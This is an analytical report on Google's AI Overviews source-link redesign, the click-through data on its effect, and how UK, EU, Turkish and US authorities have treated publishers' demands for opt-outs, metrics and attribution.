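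The calculation also assumes that every extra click on a source link is an extra visit to a website. Suppose the gardening magazine is both cited in the summary and listed in the organic results. If a reader who would have clicked the magazine's organic result clicks its card in the pop-up instead, source-link clicks rise but the magazine gets no extra visit.

The possible gain is even smaller because the pop-ups appear only on desktop, where Exposure Ninja estimates that about 35% of searches happen. At that share, if source-link clicks doubled on desktop but stayed the same on phones, the recovery would fall from 12% to about 4%. This assumes that websites lose as many clicks to AI Overviews on phones as on desktop, which no experiment has measured.

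Individual sites can depend on AI features much more than the average suggests. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the features to see how many visits they had been bringing. The 21% estimate covers both AI Mode and AI Overviews, and Google had added many links since the spring. Clicks on the site's regular listings may have risen after it opted out, so some of the visitors from AI features might have come anyway.

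### A recovery that began too early

In April 2026, the marketing agency Seer Interactive published data that looked like good news for the redesign. Its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) followed 5.47 million search phrases for 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026. On phrases with an AI Overview, the click-through rate of the brands' unpaid links fell to 1.3% by December 2025, then rose to 2.4% in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) suggested that Google "may be doing something right".

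The monthly figures show that the redesign can't have caused the recovery.

| Click-through rate of unpaid links (Seer Interactive) | Phrases with an AI Overview | Phrases without one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| January 2026 | 2.33% | 3.88% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

Almost the whole rise, 1.02 of 1.05 percentage points, had happened by January. Google launched the pop-ups on 17 February, so only the last 12 days of the data cover the new design. Even if it caused all of February's tiny increase, the rate after the launch would have been about 2.40%, only 3% higher than in January. (This assumes that Google showed the links equally often each day.)

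Rates also rose by 23% between December and January on searches without a summary, so something that affected search in general, perhaps the season, explains part of the recovery. It can't easily explain the whole recovery, because the rate on searches with a summary rose by 78%. Seer doesn't identify a cause. It warns against forecasting growth from two months of data and plans to check whether the improvement was seasonal.

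The figures also don't measure clicks on source links, although some coverage gave that impression. Goodwin, in *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, wrote that the click-through rate "on Google's AI Overviews" had climbed. Seer measured unpaid clicks from results pages that contained a summary. Its data presumably came from Search Console, which at the time mixed clicks on source links with clicks on organic results, so the rate could have risen even if clicks on source links didn't. Goodwin also repeated Seer's claim of an 85% jump, which was calculated from rounded figures and falls to 80% when the exact ones are used.

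Search Engine Roundtable noticed that Seer's rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in an earlier report but 1.8% in the new one, and asked the agency why. A likely reason is that the earlier reports covered only informational searches, for 42 organizations, while the new one added searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Comparing figures from different Seer reports could therefore show a recovery that never happened.

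### Do citations bring clicks?

Seer also compared brands that Google cited in its summaries with brands it didn't. For informational searches, the average click-through rates in 2025 were:

| Search result | Click-through rate of the brand's unpaid links |
|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 3.35% |
| AI Overview that cites the brand | 2.07% |
| AI Overview that doesn't cite the brand | 0.94% |

Cited brands got 120% more clicks per impression than uncited ones. If the citations caused this difference, Google might help publishers considerably by making source links easier to see. But Seer Interactive says it can't claim causation, because Google may be more likely to cite brands that people already tend to click on. According to Seer, Tracy McDonald, who led the research, told Inc. magazine that this was "equally possible". For example, if the gardening magazine ranks first and Google cites it,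 while a hobbyist's blog ranks ninth and isn't cited, the magazine would get more clicks even if the summary had no links.

One client also accounts for 47% of the impressions in the uncited group, and people clicked on its links only 0.20% of the time. Without that client, the uncited group's click rate is about 1.61%, and the advantage of cited brands shrinks from 120% to 29%.

Seer also labeled each search phrase according to its most recent results page and applied that label to the whole year. If Google first cited a brand in December, the brand also counts as cited in January of that year, when the page may not have had a summary. Some of the clicks in the cited group may therefore come from results pages without a summary.

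Seer's data shows why judging the redesign by click-through rates could be misleading. Between September and October 2025, the rate for cited brands fell from 2.52% to 1.21%, while their clicks barely changed, from 398,798 to 400,271. The rate halved because impressions more than doubled, from 15.8 million to 33.1 million. Seer suggests that the brands may have earned citations on more searches, or that Google may have changed how it selects sources. In November, clicks fell by a quarter. The pop-ups could also make impressions grow faster than clicks.

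### What site owners can see

At its launch on 3 June 2026, Google's Search Console report on AI features showed only impressions, not clicks (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Search Engine Journal reported that it was available worldwide by 31 August. According to Durante's *AI Search Data Is Now in Google Search Console*, the data begins on 18 May, three months after the pop-ups launched, and Google did not add earlier figures.

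Google added click data for its generative AI features to Search Console on 1 December 2026, shortly before British rules were due to require Google to supply it. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google also began grouping searches by topic, so that site owners can see roughly what people were asking. Google says it can't show individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many of them are unique.

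The new numbers are useful, but they can't be used to measure the effect of the February redesign because there is no earlier period to compare them with. The breakdowns Durante lists, by page, country, device and date, also don't separate clicks in hover pop-ups from clicks on links at the end of an answer. Wilson-Beales points out that other software can't yet get the data directly from Google, so site owners have to work in Search Console or export it by hand.

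On the typical site Wilson-Beales examined, a noticeable minority of clicks from web search came through AI features. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most. On the two sites where he looked at the age of articles, recent articles had higher click-through rates than older ones in both AI features and ordinary search, so the difference may have more to do with news than with AI.

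Small businesses may be doing better. Sanchez (2026) reported in *Search Console AI Clicks* that AI features had a higher click-through rate than regular search on most of his marketing agency's client sites. Southern's check of ten sites suggested the opposite. People may click more readily when they need a local roofer than when they wonder when to reseed a lawn. However, neither Sanchez nor Southern compared the same links before and after February.

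Site owners could try a rough test with Search Console's ordinary performance report, which includes clicks from AI features and separates desktop from phones. They could compare clicks from question searches on each kind of device in the weeks before and after 17 February. If clicks rose on desktop but not on phones, the pop-ups might be the reason. But if source-link clicks doubled from three to six per 100 searches, total clicks would rise by only about 8%, and a site's traffic can easily change that much for other reasons. Phone users also got new icons the same day, so the test would at best measure the pop-ups' additional effect. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

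### How to measure the effect

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to the old or the new link design and show both groups the same summaries with the same sources. It would count clicks on source links and total clicks to outside websites. Without the total, researchers couldn't tell whether the pop-ups had brought new visits or merely taken clicks from the organic results. The experiment should run for several weeks, since people may open the pop-ups out of curiosity at first.

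Google could do this on phones as well as desktop, and its February announcement mentioned testing. To settle the question, it would need to publish the clicks on source links and the total outbound clicks per search for each group.

Outside researchers could adapt the browser extension that Agarwal and Sen used to hide AI Overviews. The adapted version would recreate the old icons and side column for half the participants. It would also have to recreate the February design for the other half, because Google has changed its links several times since then.

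The study would need more searches to detect a smaller effect. If people click on a source link in three of every 100 searches with a summary, about 750 such searches per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Having the same chance of detecting a 10% increase would take about 53,000 per group. Both numbers are minimums, because searches by the same person tend to be similar and so provide less information than searches by different people. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups together made about 29,400 searches with a summary. A study of that size could probably detect a doubling but would likely miss a 10% increase.

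Counting hovers would be easier, but people often hover over a source without opening it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) studied how people use the references in chatbot answers and found more hovers than clicks on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. The researchers think people prefer a quick preview to opening the source.

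*Seeing to Think* (2026) found a much larger gap in an experiment where people wrote essays with a chatbot's help. It tested four ways of displaying sources, including a sidebar and a hover design. People with the sidebar moved their pointers over source cards an average of 33 times. In every design, people clicked to explore the cards fewer than two times on average. They also hovered over cards significantly more often with the sidebar than with the hover design, perhaps because the sidebar's cards were always visible and pointers passed over them by accident. A chatbot isn't a search page, and people writing essays have unusual reasons to look at sources. Even so, the number of hovers depends on the layout and can be high when clicks are few.

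Counting abandoned searches, in which the user clicks on nothing, has a different problem, because some of these searches are successful. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed 6,904 searches. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned ones successful, usually because the results page had already given the person what they needed. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the share among all abandoned searches may differ.

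A drop in abandoned searches after the redesign could mean that people found the source links more useful, or that they found the summaries less useful and had to look elsewhere. In one Microsoft experiment with a new ranking system, clicks improved while the estimated number of successful searches without a click fell. On Google, a search also stops counting as abandoned when someone clicks from an AI Overview to AI Mode, which doesn't send a visitor to any website.

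## What have regulators and courts required of Google?

The United Kingdom has gone furthest. Since 3 December 2026, it has legally required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, give them figures on how people use the pages that remain, and attribute those pages clearly. Turkey's competition authority has ordered Google to offer news publishers a similar choice. The European Commission is still investigating, and a US federal judge has dismissed three lawsuits. None of these authorities has specified how Google's source links should look.

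### How the UK rule came about

The CMA's power over Google comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the Act, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that activity. It has to show that each rule is proportionate to its aim, but it doesn't have to prove that the company has broken competition law.

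The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025 and published a draft Publisher Conduct Requirement on 28 January 2026. On 18 March, while the CMA was considering the responses, Google announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search. The CMA imposed the final version, its first conduct requirement for Google, on 3 June and gave the company six months to comply, which three publishers and trade bodies had called too long. The CMA allowed Google nine months, until 3 March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages, because that needs more engineering. The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

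The main duties apply to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An American gardening magazine can keep its page on dandelions out of an answer shown in Leeds, but the rule gives it no such right over an answer shown in Ohio. The CMA included foreign publishers so that British sites wouldn't lose readers to rivals with different options.

### Controls and explanations

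The CMA's binding *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls to withhold their pages from training and grounding. The controls must cover AI features in Search and products outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. For grounding in Search, publishers must be able to withhold a whole section of a site and, from March, a single page.

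Google also isn't allowed to get around a publisher's choice by getting the same pages from someone else. It can still use open-source datasets that contain them, although many publishers objected that some of these datasets are legally questionable. And it doesn't have to remove pages from models it has already trained.

Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A site might accept a source link in an AI Overview, which appears above the organic results, but not in an AI Mode answer, which replaces them. The CMA agreed that separate controls could work, but thought they might make the system too complicated and saw no evidence that publishers needed them.

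Google must also explain how it uses publishers' pages and what each control does. It may leave out commercial information if publishing it could significantly harm Google's legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA when it does. It can't leave out information merely because it might make publishers more likely to use the controls. The CMA dropped a requirement to list every product the controls cover after Google objected that its products change too often for a fixed list.

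### Figures on readers

Another clause entitles publishers to "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engage with their pages in AI features. The CMA expects Google to report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for these features separately from the rest of Search. Google added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, two days before the duty took effect.

Sixteen respondents to the consultation asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google told the CMA that people increasingly move between the two, so separate counts would misrepresent their behavior and fluctuate too much to be useful. The CMA accepted combined figures. So if the gardening magazine's clicks from AI features fall, it won't know whether fewer people are clicking in AI Overviews or its readers have moved to AI Mode. Google is right that the boundary between the features has blurred, though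 that happened because Google merged them.

The CMA was firmer about the quality of clicks. Google argued that publishers already had the tools to judge click quality, and that having to produce new measures would put Google at a disadvantage against competitors with no such duty. The CMA disagreed that existing information was enough, and its solution was for Google to label visits so that publishers can tell whether a reader came from an AI feature or another part of Search.

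This is more useful than another average from Google because the gardening magazine could use its own software to check whether readers from AI answers stay longer or subscribe more often. Search Console can't show that because it stops counting at the click. Each site could use such labels to test Google's claim about better visits, but not its claim about "bounce clicks", since the labels describe only the readers who still arrive.

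### What publishers wanted from attribution

The attribution duty concerns source links most directly. The January draft required Google to take reasonable steps to ensure "sufficient" attribution. The BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and others joined the trade bodies in asking for either "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard.

Google replied that a rule was unnecessary because it already had good reason to credit its sources, and would have more once publishers could withdraw their pages. It also warned that the draft could make Search worse to use and reduce clicks to publishers.

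Google's most specific objection was to the draft guidance, which referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Suppose the model reads ten pages about lawns and all of them recommend reseeding in early autumn. Removing any one of them wouldn't change the answer, so it's hard to say which contributed significantly. Google feared that, to be safe, it would have to show dozens of sources, some irrelevant or unreliable.

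That objection is convincing, but the other two are weaker. Google might improve its attribution to keep the BBC, but it would hardly notice if the gardening magazine left, because nine other pages give the same advice. A reader who sees forty links may well click none of them, but the CMA's account of Google's response contains no data on this, and by October Google was presenting "substantial increases" in links as a way to connect people with the web.

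The CMA kept the duty but rewrote it.

| Part of the attribution duty | January draft | Final version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Sufficient" attribution | Clear and accurate attribution |
| Sources covered | Guidance referred to a "significant contribution" | No such test |
| Reaching the source | Mentioned in the guidance | "Clear means to access" the page, in the rule itself |
| Accuracy of answers | Guidance referred to factuality metrics | Google must explain how it ensures and measures factuality |

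Google only has to take "reasonable steps" towards this standard. The CMA's notice also allows for "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity", so Google can defend a less visible link by arguing that a more visible one would clutter the answer.

### Why the CMA stopped there

The CMA recognized that people can reasonably disagree about the best way to show sources. It worried that prescribing a design could make Search worse for users or hold back new ideas. Google's record in 2026 supports the second concern, because a detailed rule about the right-hand column would have been out of date within weeks of the January draft.

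However, this is a better argument against a prescribed design than against a minimum standard. For example, the CMA could have required every answer to name each source without users having to hover or tap, and left the rest to Google. Publishers could then have checked whether Google complied, whereas under the final wording they have to argue about what is clear and reasonable.

In a second concession on factual accuracy, the CMA did not require Google to publish its error rates. Publishing them could have put Google at a disadvantage because competitors' rates would be unknown, and the CMA had seen no evidence that Google's were worse. Readers and publishers will therefore learn what Google does about errors, but not necessarily how many remain.

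Some publishers also wanted a formal way to complain when an answer credits them with something they didn't write. The CMA decided this would be too burdensome for a company that indexes several billion websites. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, and to publishers' ability to withdraw the affected pages.

Neither is a good substitute. If an AI Overview wrongly cites the gardening magazine for a dangerous dose of weedkiller, the magazine can't learn from a thumbs-down whether anyone has looked into the error. Withdrawing the page should remove the false citation, but it also removes the page from every answer that cites it correctly.

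### Would the February links comply?

The CMA did not assess Google's hover pop-ups in its final decision, but they would probably satisfy the attribution clause.

On desktop, one click in the pop-up opens the source, which seems a clear means of reaching it. A phone requires two taps, which is less convenient, but the clause leaves some design choices open, and Google could argue that a small screen has no space for more.

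The main practical difference between what publishers requested and what they got is the word "prominent". It would have made Google's position harder to defend, because source names stay hidden until the reader does something.

The new pop-up can't affect accuracy, which depends on whether a cited page supports the statement beside it. But it makes errors harder to find when it lists several sources for one passage, because a reader may have to open all of them. Xu and colleagues found no clear support for about one claim in nine. That may not breach the rule either, since Google has to take reasonable steps rather than achieve a particular error rate.

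The older design, with its column of source cards, might have complied too. If so, the clause wouldn't have required the February change and wouldn't prevent Google from moving links further down an answer. An AI Overview would be more likely to breach the clause if its only links opened AI Mode or another Google search, since readers would have no clear way to reach the sources.

The CMA may judge the clause's effectiveness by how many links AI answers contain and how often they appear, or by evidence on users' trust. It also plans to use impressions, clicks and referral data to assess whether the rule as a whole helps publishers keep their traffic.

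### Why Google can keep one crawler

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI answers. Many publishers asked the CMA to make Google use a separate crawler for each. The gardening magazine could then itself have blocked the AI crawler and allowed the search crawler, instead of relying on a setting that Google operates. It could also have seen how often Google crawled its site for each purpose.

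The BBC, Guardian Media Group and Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, were among those who preferred this option. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. Google called the option an extreme remedy that would disrupt Search, and Microsoft also told the CMA that requiring it would be disproportionate.

The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, and chose the controls because they should cost much less. A second crawler would have to cover the whole web again. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's other crawlers together made up less than 8%, so the costs of those smaller crawlers are a poor guide to the cost of a second Googlebot. Websites would also have to handle the extra visits, and although the burden on each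 site might be small, Google's index contains billions of sites.

The CMA used Google's own cost estimates as a rough guide, although several publishers distrusted them. Its argument about trust is stronger. Someone would have to check Google's internal systems whether Google used one crawler or two, because even with two it could give an AI model a page it had collected for search. AI Overviews already work from the search index, so this wouldn't require another copy of the page.

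Separate crawlers would still have given publishers some evidence of their own. The CMA didn't think publishers needed that evidence, and without it they depend more on the regulator.

### Checking that Google complies

Google may not penalize publishers for using the controls, for example by ranking their pages lower in ordinary search. The CMA added this ban after the consultation because publishers might fear that opting out in the UK would hurt their rankings elsewhere. Unlike the other duties, the ban isn't limited to answers shown to people in the UK.

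A publisher would struggle to prove a breach. If the gardening magazine opts out and its weedkiller page falls from third to seventh, the cause could be retaliation, a change to Google's ranking system, or better competing pages. Google can compare sites that opted out with similar sites that didn't, and the CMA can demand the data. A separate CMA requirement, reported in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026), should also help because it obliges Google to rank organic results objectively.

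Google must send compliance reports to the CMA every six months in the first year, and then annually if the regulator is generally satisfied. The reports must include data on how many publishers use each control and a summary of the feedback Google received. The CMA expects to make Google publish a version without confidential details.

Several publishers asked for an independent audit at the start. Google called third-party audits inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided that Google's implementation plan and regular reports made an initial audit unnecessary. The CMA can still appoint outside experts or open an investigation if it suspects a breach. As of 5 December 2026, the duties had been in force for two days, too short a time to judge reliably whether Google is complying.

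The rule does not require Google to pay publishers for their pages. The CMA says it will bring forward further measures if publishers still can't get a "fair exchange of value".

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025 under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and without letting them refuse this use and still appear in Search. It is also examining whether Google's access to content, including YouTube videos, puts competing AI developers at a disadvantage.

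The Commission faces a harder task than the CMA did because it must establish an abuse before it can order Google to end it. In June 2026, while the investigation was under way, Google planned to offer its new opt-out worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). That weakens the complaint that publishers have no choice, provided they can afford to opt out.

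The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026). The questions covered whether publishers planned to opt out and which commercial factors would affect their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If most publishers replied that they couldn't risk losing their place in AI answers, the Commission could argue that the opt-out isn't a real choice. Google could answer that publishers stay because the links are valuable to them.

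In October, five French publishers' associations filed a complaint with evidence from Google's launch in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The late launch could help investigators because French sites have recent traffic figures from before and after it. But it came just before the August holidays, when many sites' traffic changes anyway, so a simple comparison could mislead.

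The investigation was still open at the end of October. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

In a separate decision on 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google had favored its own services, including shopping comparison and flights, in search results. The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) was based on the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest online platforms. The Commission fined Google €460 million, but the finding did not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

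### Turkey's interim order

Turkey's Competition Board acted faster, beginning a preliminary inquiry on 27 August 2026 and adopting interim measures on 8 October. The country's competition authority announced the measures and a full investigation on 2 November. According to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google must not discriminate between news publishers, must set terms that reflect the economic value of their content, and must let them decide on its use in AI without losing visibility elsewhere on Google.

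The Turkish authority's order is narrower than the UK rule in that it protects news publishers, so the gardening magazine might get nothing from it. But it is also broader, because it makes the value of content part of Google's obligations, while the CMA has so far left that value to negotiation. It is unclear how much difference this makes, because the announcement gives no deadline, technical instructions or method for calculating the value.

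The investigation also covers possible harm to AI chatbots that compete with Google. Chatbot companies may have to pay publishers for their pages or do without them, while Google gets the pages through Search. If that is the authority's concern, it resembles one of the European Commission's.

### The American lawsuits

In the United States, publishers have sued Google under existing antitrust law and lost each time. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, filed the most important case in September 2025. Chegg, an education technology company, filed a similar one earlier that year.

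Their argument began with Google's dominance in search, which the same judge, Amit Mehta, had found to be an illegal monopoly in 2024. Publishers depend on Google search for readers. According to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), the companies said this dependence forced them to let Google use their work in AI answers without payment or risk losing visibility, and that Google then used the answers to keep readers who would have visited their sites.

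They alleged that this was reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company agrees to supply something only if the other side supplies something in return. Here, Google would be trading search traffic for content. They also alleged tying, in which a company makes people accept one product to get another, and attempted monopolization.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that AI Overviews are part of Search rather than a separate product, that publishers could leave its index, and that Penske was trying to stop the natural evolution of search. At a hearing, Google's lawyers described the exchange of pages for visitors as a "vague historical course of dealing", according to a Search Engine Journal report citing Jason Kint, head of the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next. Kint thought the judge seemed unreceptive to Google's view.

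On 30 September 2026, Mehta dismissed both cases. He wrote that publishers had only an expectation of traffic, which reflects how a search engine ordinarily works, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", as Bryant (2026) reported in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. The companies hadn't described any negotiated terms, promises or messages that showed a bargain, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*.

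The tying claim failed too, because the companies hadn't shown that AI Overviews were a separate product, and the attempted monopolization claim failed because their definition of the market was too vague. The judge did not rule on their claims under state law, according to a Japanese account of the ruling, 久遠 (2026), *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*.

The legal claim based on the exchange that supported much of the web failed because the exchange was informal. The CMA, however, could regulate the exchange without finding a contract, because its powers depend on Google's position in the market.

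Mehta did not decide whether AI Overviews take traffic from websites, because at this stage a judge generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would break the law. Better evidence of lost clicks, such as Agarwal and Sen's experiment, wouldn't have supplied the missing agreement. He wrote that he was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but considered antitrust law no substitute for legislation.

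A year earlier, when Mehta decided what Google had to do about its search monopoly, he refused to include protections for publishers. He did so partly because the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher", Digiday reported. He also considered the issue outside the scope of that case.

In March 2026, he dismissed a third lawsuit, brought by the owners of local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi. According to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026), he found that they lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) and hadn't plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news.

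One judge made all these American decisions, so another court might interpret the law differently. Google and the US Department of Justice have appealed in the search monopoly case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. But that appeal is separate from the lawsuits over AI Overviews. Kint said after the September ruling that "someone with authority" would eventually have to act, and Mehta said that was a job for lawmakers.

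## Why was an opt-out called a "huge engineering project"?

Sulina Connal, a Google executive, explained in February 2026 that Google's AI answers and its ordinary results use the same index and some of the same AI models, so letting a site leave the AI answers but stay in the ordinary results took real engineering work. But "huge" would better describe changes to the models themselves, and the switch Google released that summer only controls which pages the models can use when they write an answer. Google had considered such a switch in 2024, and an internal document shows that commercial considerations played a part in its thinking.

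### What Connal said in London

Connal is Google's managing director for news and books partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. On 11 February 2026, two weeks after the CMA published its draft rule, she spoke to editors and product leaders at a conference held by FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consultancy. According to Tobitt, she said Google had heard publishers ask for more control "pretty consistently" and was exploring it. But she said the new controls were a "complex engineering, huge engineering project" because "AI is integral to how search works". Google aimed to offer "simple, scalable tools".

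Connal didn't say which part of the work was so large. Search Engine Roundtable took her to mean that Google had to block pages from its AI features without affecting the rest of Search. That is probably right, since Google could already remove a page from Search altogether.

Her explanation is true but incomplete. Google used AI models in Search for years before it wrote summaries with them, for example to recognize that "a lawn that's full of weeds" and "getting rid of dandelions" describe similar problems. But publishers mainly wanted to stop Google from using their pages to write answers, and weren't asking to leave the part of Search that used AI in this older way.

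### Why the older controls fell short

In February 2026, publishers had four main ways to limit what Google did with their pages. None of them let a publisher remove a page from AI answers and keep its normal search listing.

| Control | Ordinary search listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Effectively disappears | Google can't use the page |
| noindex | Disappears | Google doesn't use the page |
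| nosnippet | Stays, without its descriptive text | Google doesn't use the page |
| Google-Extended | Stays as it was | Google can still use the page |

Site owners can block Googlebot in robots.txt, a text file of instructions for crawlers in the site's main folder. Google uses this crawler for both ordinary results and AI answers, so blocking it affects both. A noindex tag in the code of a single page keeps that page out of Google's index, though Google can still read it.

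The nosnippet tag comes closest to what publishers wanted. It keeps a page out of AI answers and leaves its link in the organic results, but it removes the short extract that helps people decide whether to click. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published with the draft rule, cites Google's finding that showing less detail about publishers' pages cut their traffic by 45%. Google published that figure in 2019, before it had AI answers, in a blog post calling for changes to the European Union's copyright directive.

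In the first invented example, the gardening magazine got 32,000 visits a month from search when AI Overviews cited it, including 2,000 through the source link. If it used nosnippet to keep its advice out of the summary, it would lose those 2,000 visits and 45% of the other 30,000. That would leave 16,500, a loss of almost half its search traffic.

Google-Extended has no such drawback, but it doesn't apply to Search. This robots.txt entry stops Google from using a site's pages to train future Gemini models. It also stops Google from grounding answers in those pages in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a Google service for companies that build their own AI products. Googlebot still visits the site. AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search, so they can still retrieve the magazine's page on dandelions and summarize it.

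Several publishers told the CMA that they weren't sure what Google-Extended covered, and a few said this was one reason they hadn't used it. An internal Google document seen by the CMA showed that sites opted out of Google-Extended less often than they blocked similar crawlers, such as OpenAI's.

### Keeping a page in Search but out of the answer

An opt-out has to work after Google retrieves pages from its index but before it gives them to the model. The magazine's page must stay in the index and remain eligible for its usual place in the organic results, but Google must leave it out of what the model receives. Google has to do this for every fan-out query, since a page left out for "how to fix a lawn" could come back through "remove weeds without chemicals".

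Google told the CMA that such a control was technically feasible but would involve "massive complexity", because it had to connect directly to the systems that crawl pages, index them and produce search results. If the filter missed a page, Google would break its promise to the publisher, and if it removed too much, a site could vanish from the ordinary results and lose visitors who had nothing to do with AI.

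However, Google had already built much of what an opt-out needed. Pages with the nosnippet tag stay in the index and can appear in organic results, but Google doesn't use them to create AI Overviews. The tag also removes the text under the link, and Google had no setting that excluded pages from AI Overviews without doing that. In January, the CMA similarly said it expected a new control to work largely within Google's existing systems.

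Connecting that setting to AI Mode, AI Overviews and any later features still takes work, and Google has to test it at enormous scale. But this work extends something Google already did, so "huge" is hard to justify for this part of the project.

### Applying the choice to single pages

A publisher may want to withdraw one page from AI answers but leave the rest of its site in, perhaps because an AI Overview has garbled the page's advice on weedkiller doses. The robots.txt file works well for whole sites and sections, but the obvious tool for a single page is a tag in the page's code. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association told the CMA that Google could introduce a tag similar to those it already supports.

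Google objected that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and to publishers. Presumably it meant the delay in detecting a new tag, which it sees only when it next crawls the page. The CMA found no evidence that page-level choice would require more crawling. Google faces the same delay with noindex, and for urgent cases Search Console already has a tool that temporarily hides a page from the results.

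Google later agreed that page-level control was feasible but worried about building the wrong system. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a group working on a common way for websites to state their preferences about AI. If the industry settled on a different method, both Google and publishers might have to do the work twice.

That concern is reasonable, but it's more about standards than difficulty. Google also argued that it should not have to make the page-level controls automatable, fast-acting or compatible with other systems. A newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a day would get little use from a control that must be set by hand for each one.

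### Pages a model has already learned from

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers as it processes text, mixing what it learns from a vast number of pages. Unlike the index, the model contains no separate copy of the magazine's article that Google could delete. The only dependable way to remove the article's influence is to retrain the model without it. Google told the CMA that it couldn't remove pages from models it had already trained.

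For AI Overviews, this matters less than it might seem. Google told the CMA that the summaries closely follow the pages it retrieves, so once it stops giving the model the magazine's article, few of the article's details should reach readers.

After the magazine opts out, an AI Overview can still give common advice, such as reseeding a lawn in early autumn, because other sites give the same advice and it probably appeared many times in the model's training data. No search control could prevent this, though the magazine may see it as a failure of the opt-out.

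### Models that do more than one job

Connal's explanation fits Google's objection to a control over fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. Google told the CMA that it uses fine-tuned models to understand queries and rank pages as well as to write answers. If publishers withheld their pages from that training, Google might become worse at judging those pages' relevance and rank them too low. To avoid this, Google might have to build and maintain two sets of models.

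DMG Media and Guardian Media Group replied that Google already used separate systems to rank pages and write answers. Both sides seem to be partly right. Google later told the CMA that it could keep pages withheld through Google-Extended out of the fine-tuning of models it uses only for AI answers, and that it didn't expect to need another control to do so. Google therefore has at least some models that don't rank pages, and it can treat them differently.

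Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, had raised a related problem in court in May 2025. The US Department of Justice wanted publishers to be able to opt out of each AI model and each product separately. Reid testified that every feature on the results page would then need its own model, which would require more chips and make it harder to answer quickly. She said this "adds enormous complexity", according to NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a republished Bloomberg report.

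Her argument works for training, because a model trained on the magazine's article can't undo that training for AI Mode alone and keep it for AI Overviews. But leaving the article out of grounding in one feature doesn't require a second model. The same model can answer with the article among its sources in one feature and without it in another.

### How much time and money Google said it needed

Google told the CMA that it intended to release key parts of the control within the proposed six months, but that page-level choice would take nine. These periods are the best support for Connal's description, because work that takes that long is a substantial project even for a company with as many engineers as Google. But Google had a reason to ask for plenty of time, since it would break the law if it finished late.

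Before Connal spoke, Google had also given the CMA an estimate of when the control could go live. The CMA contrasted this estimate with Google's claim of "massive complexity", which suggests it found the estimate fairly short. But it blacked out the figure in the published document, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

The evidence on cost is just as incomplete. Google said the new control's cost was uncertain but lower than that of running separate crawlers for search and AI, which it estimated at more than £150 million a year. In January, the CMA expected the control's cost to be "material", though much lower than that of separate crawlers.

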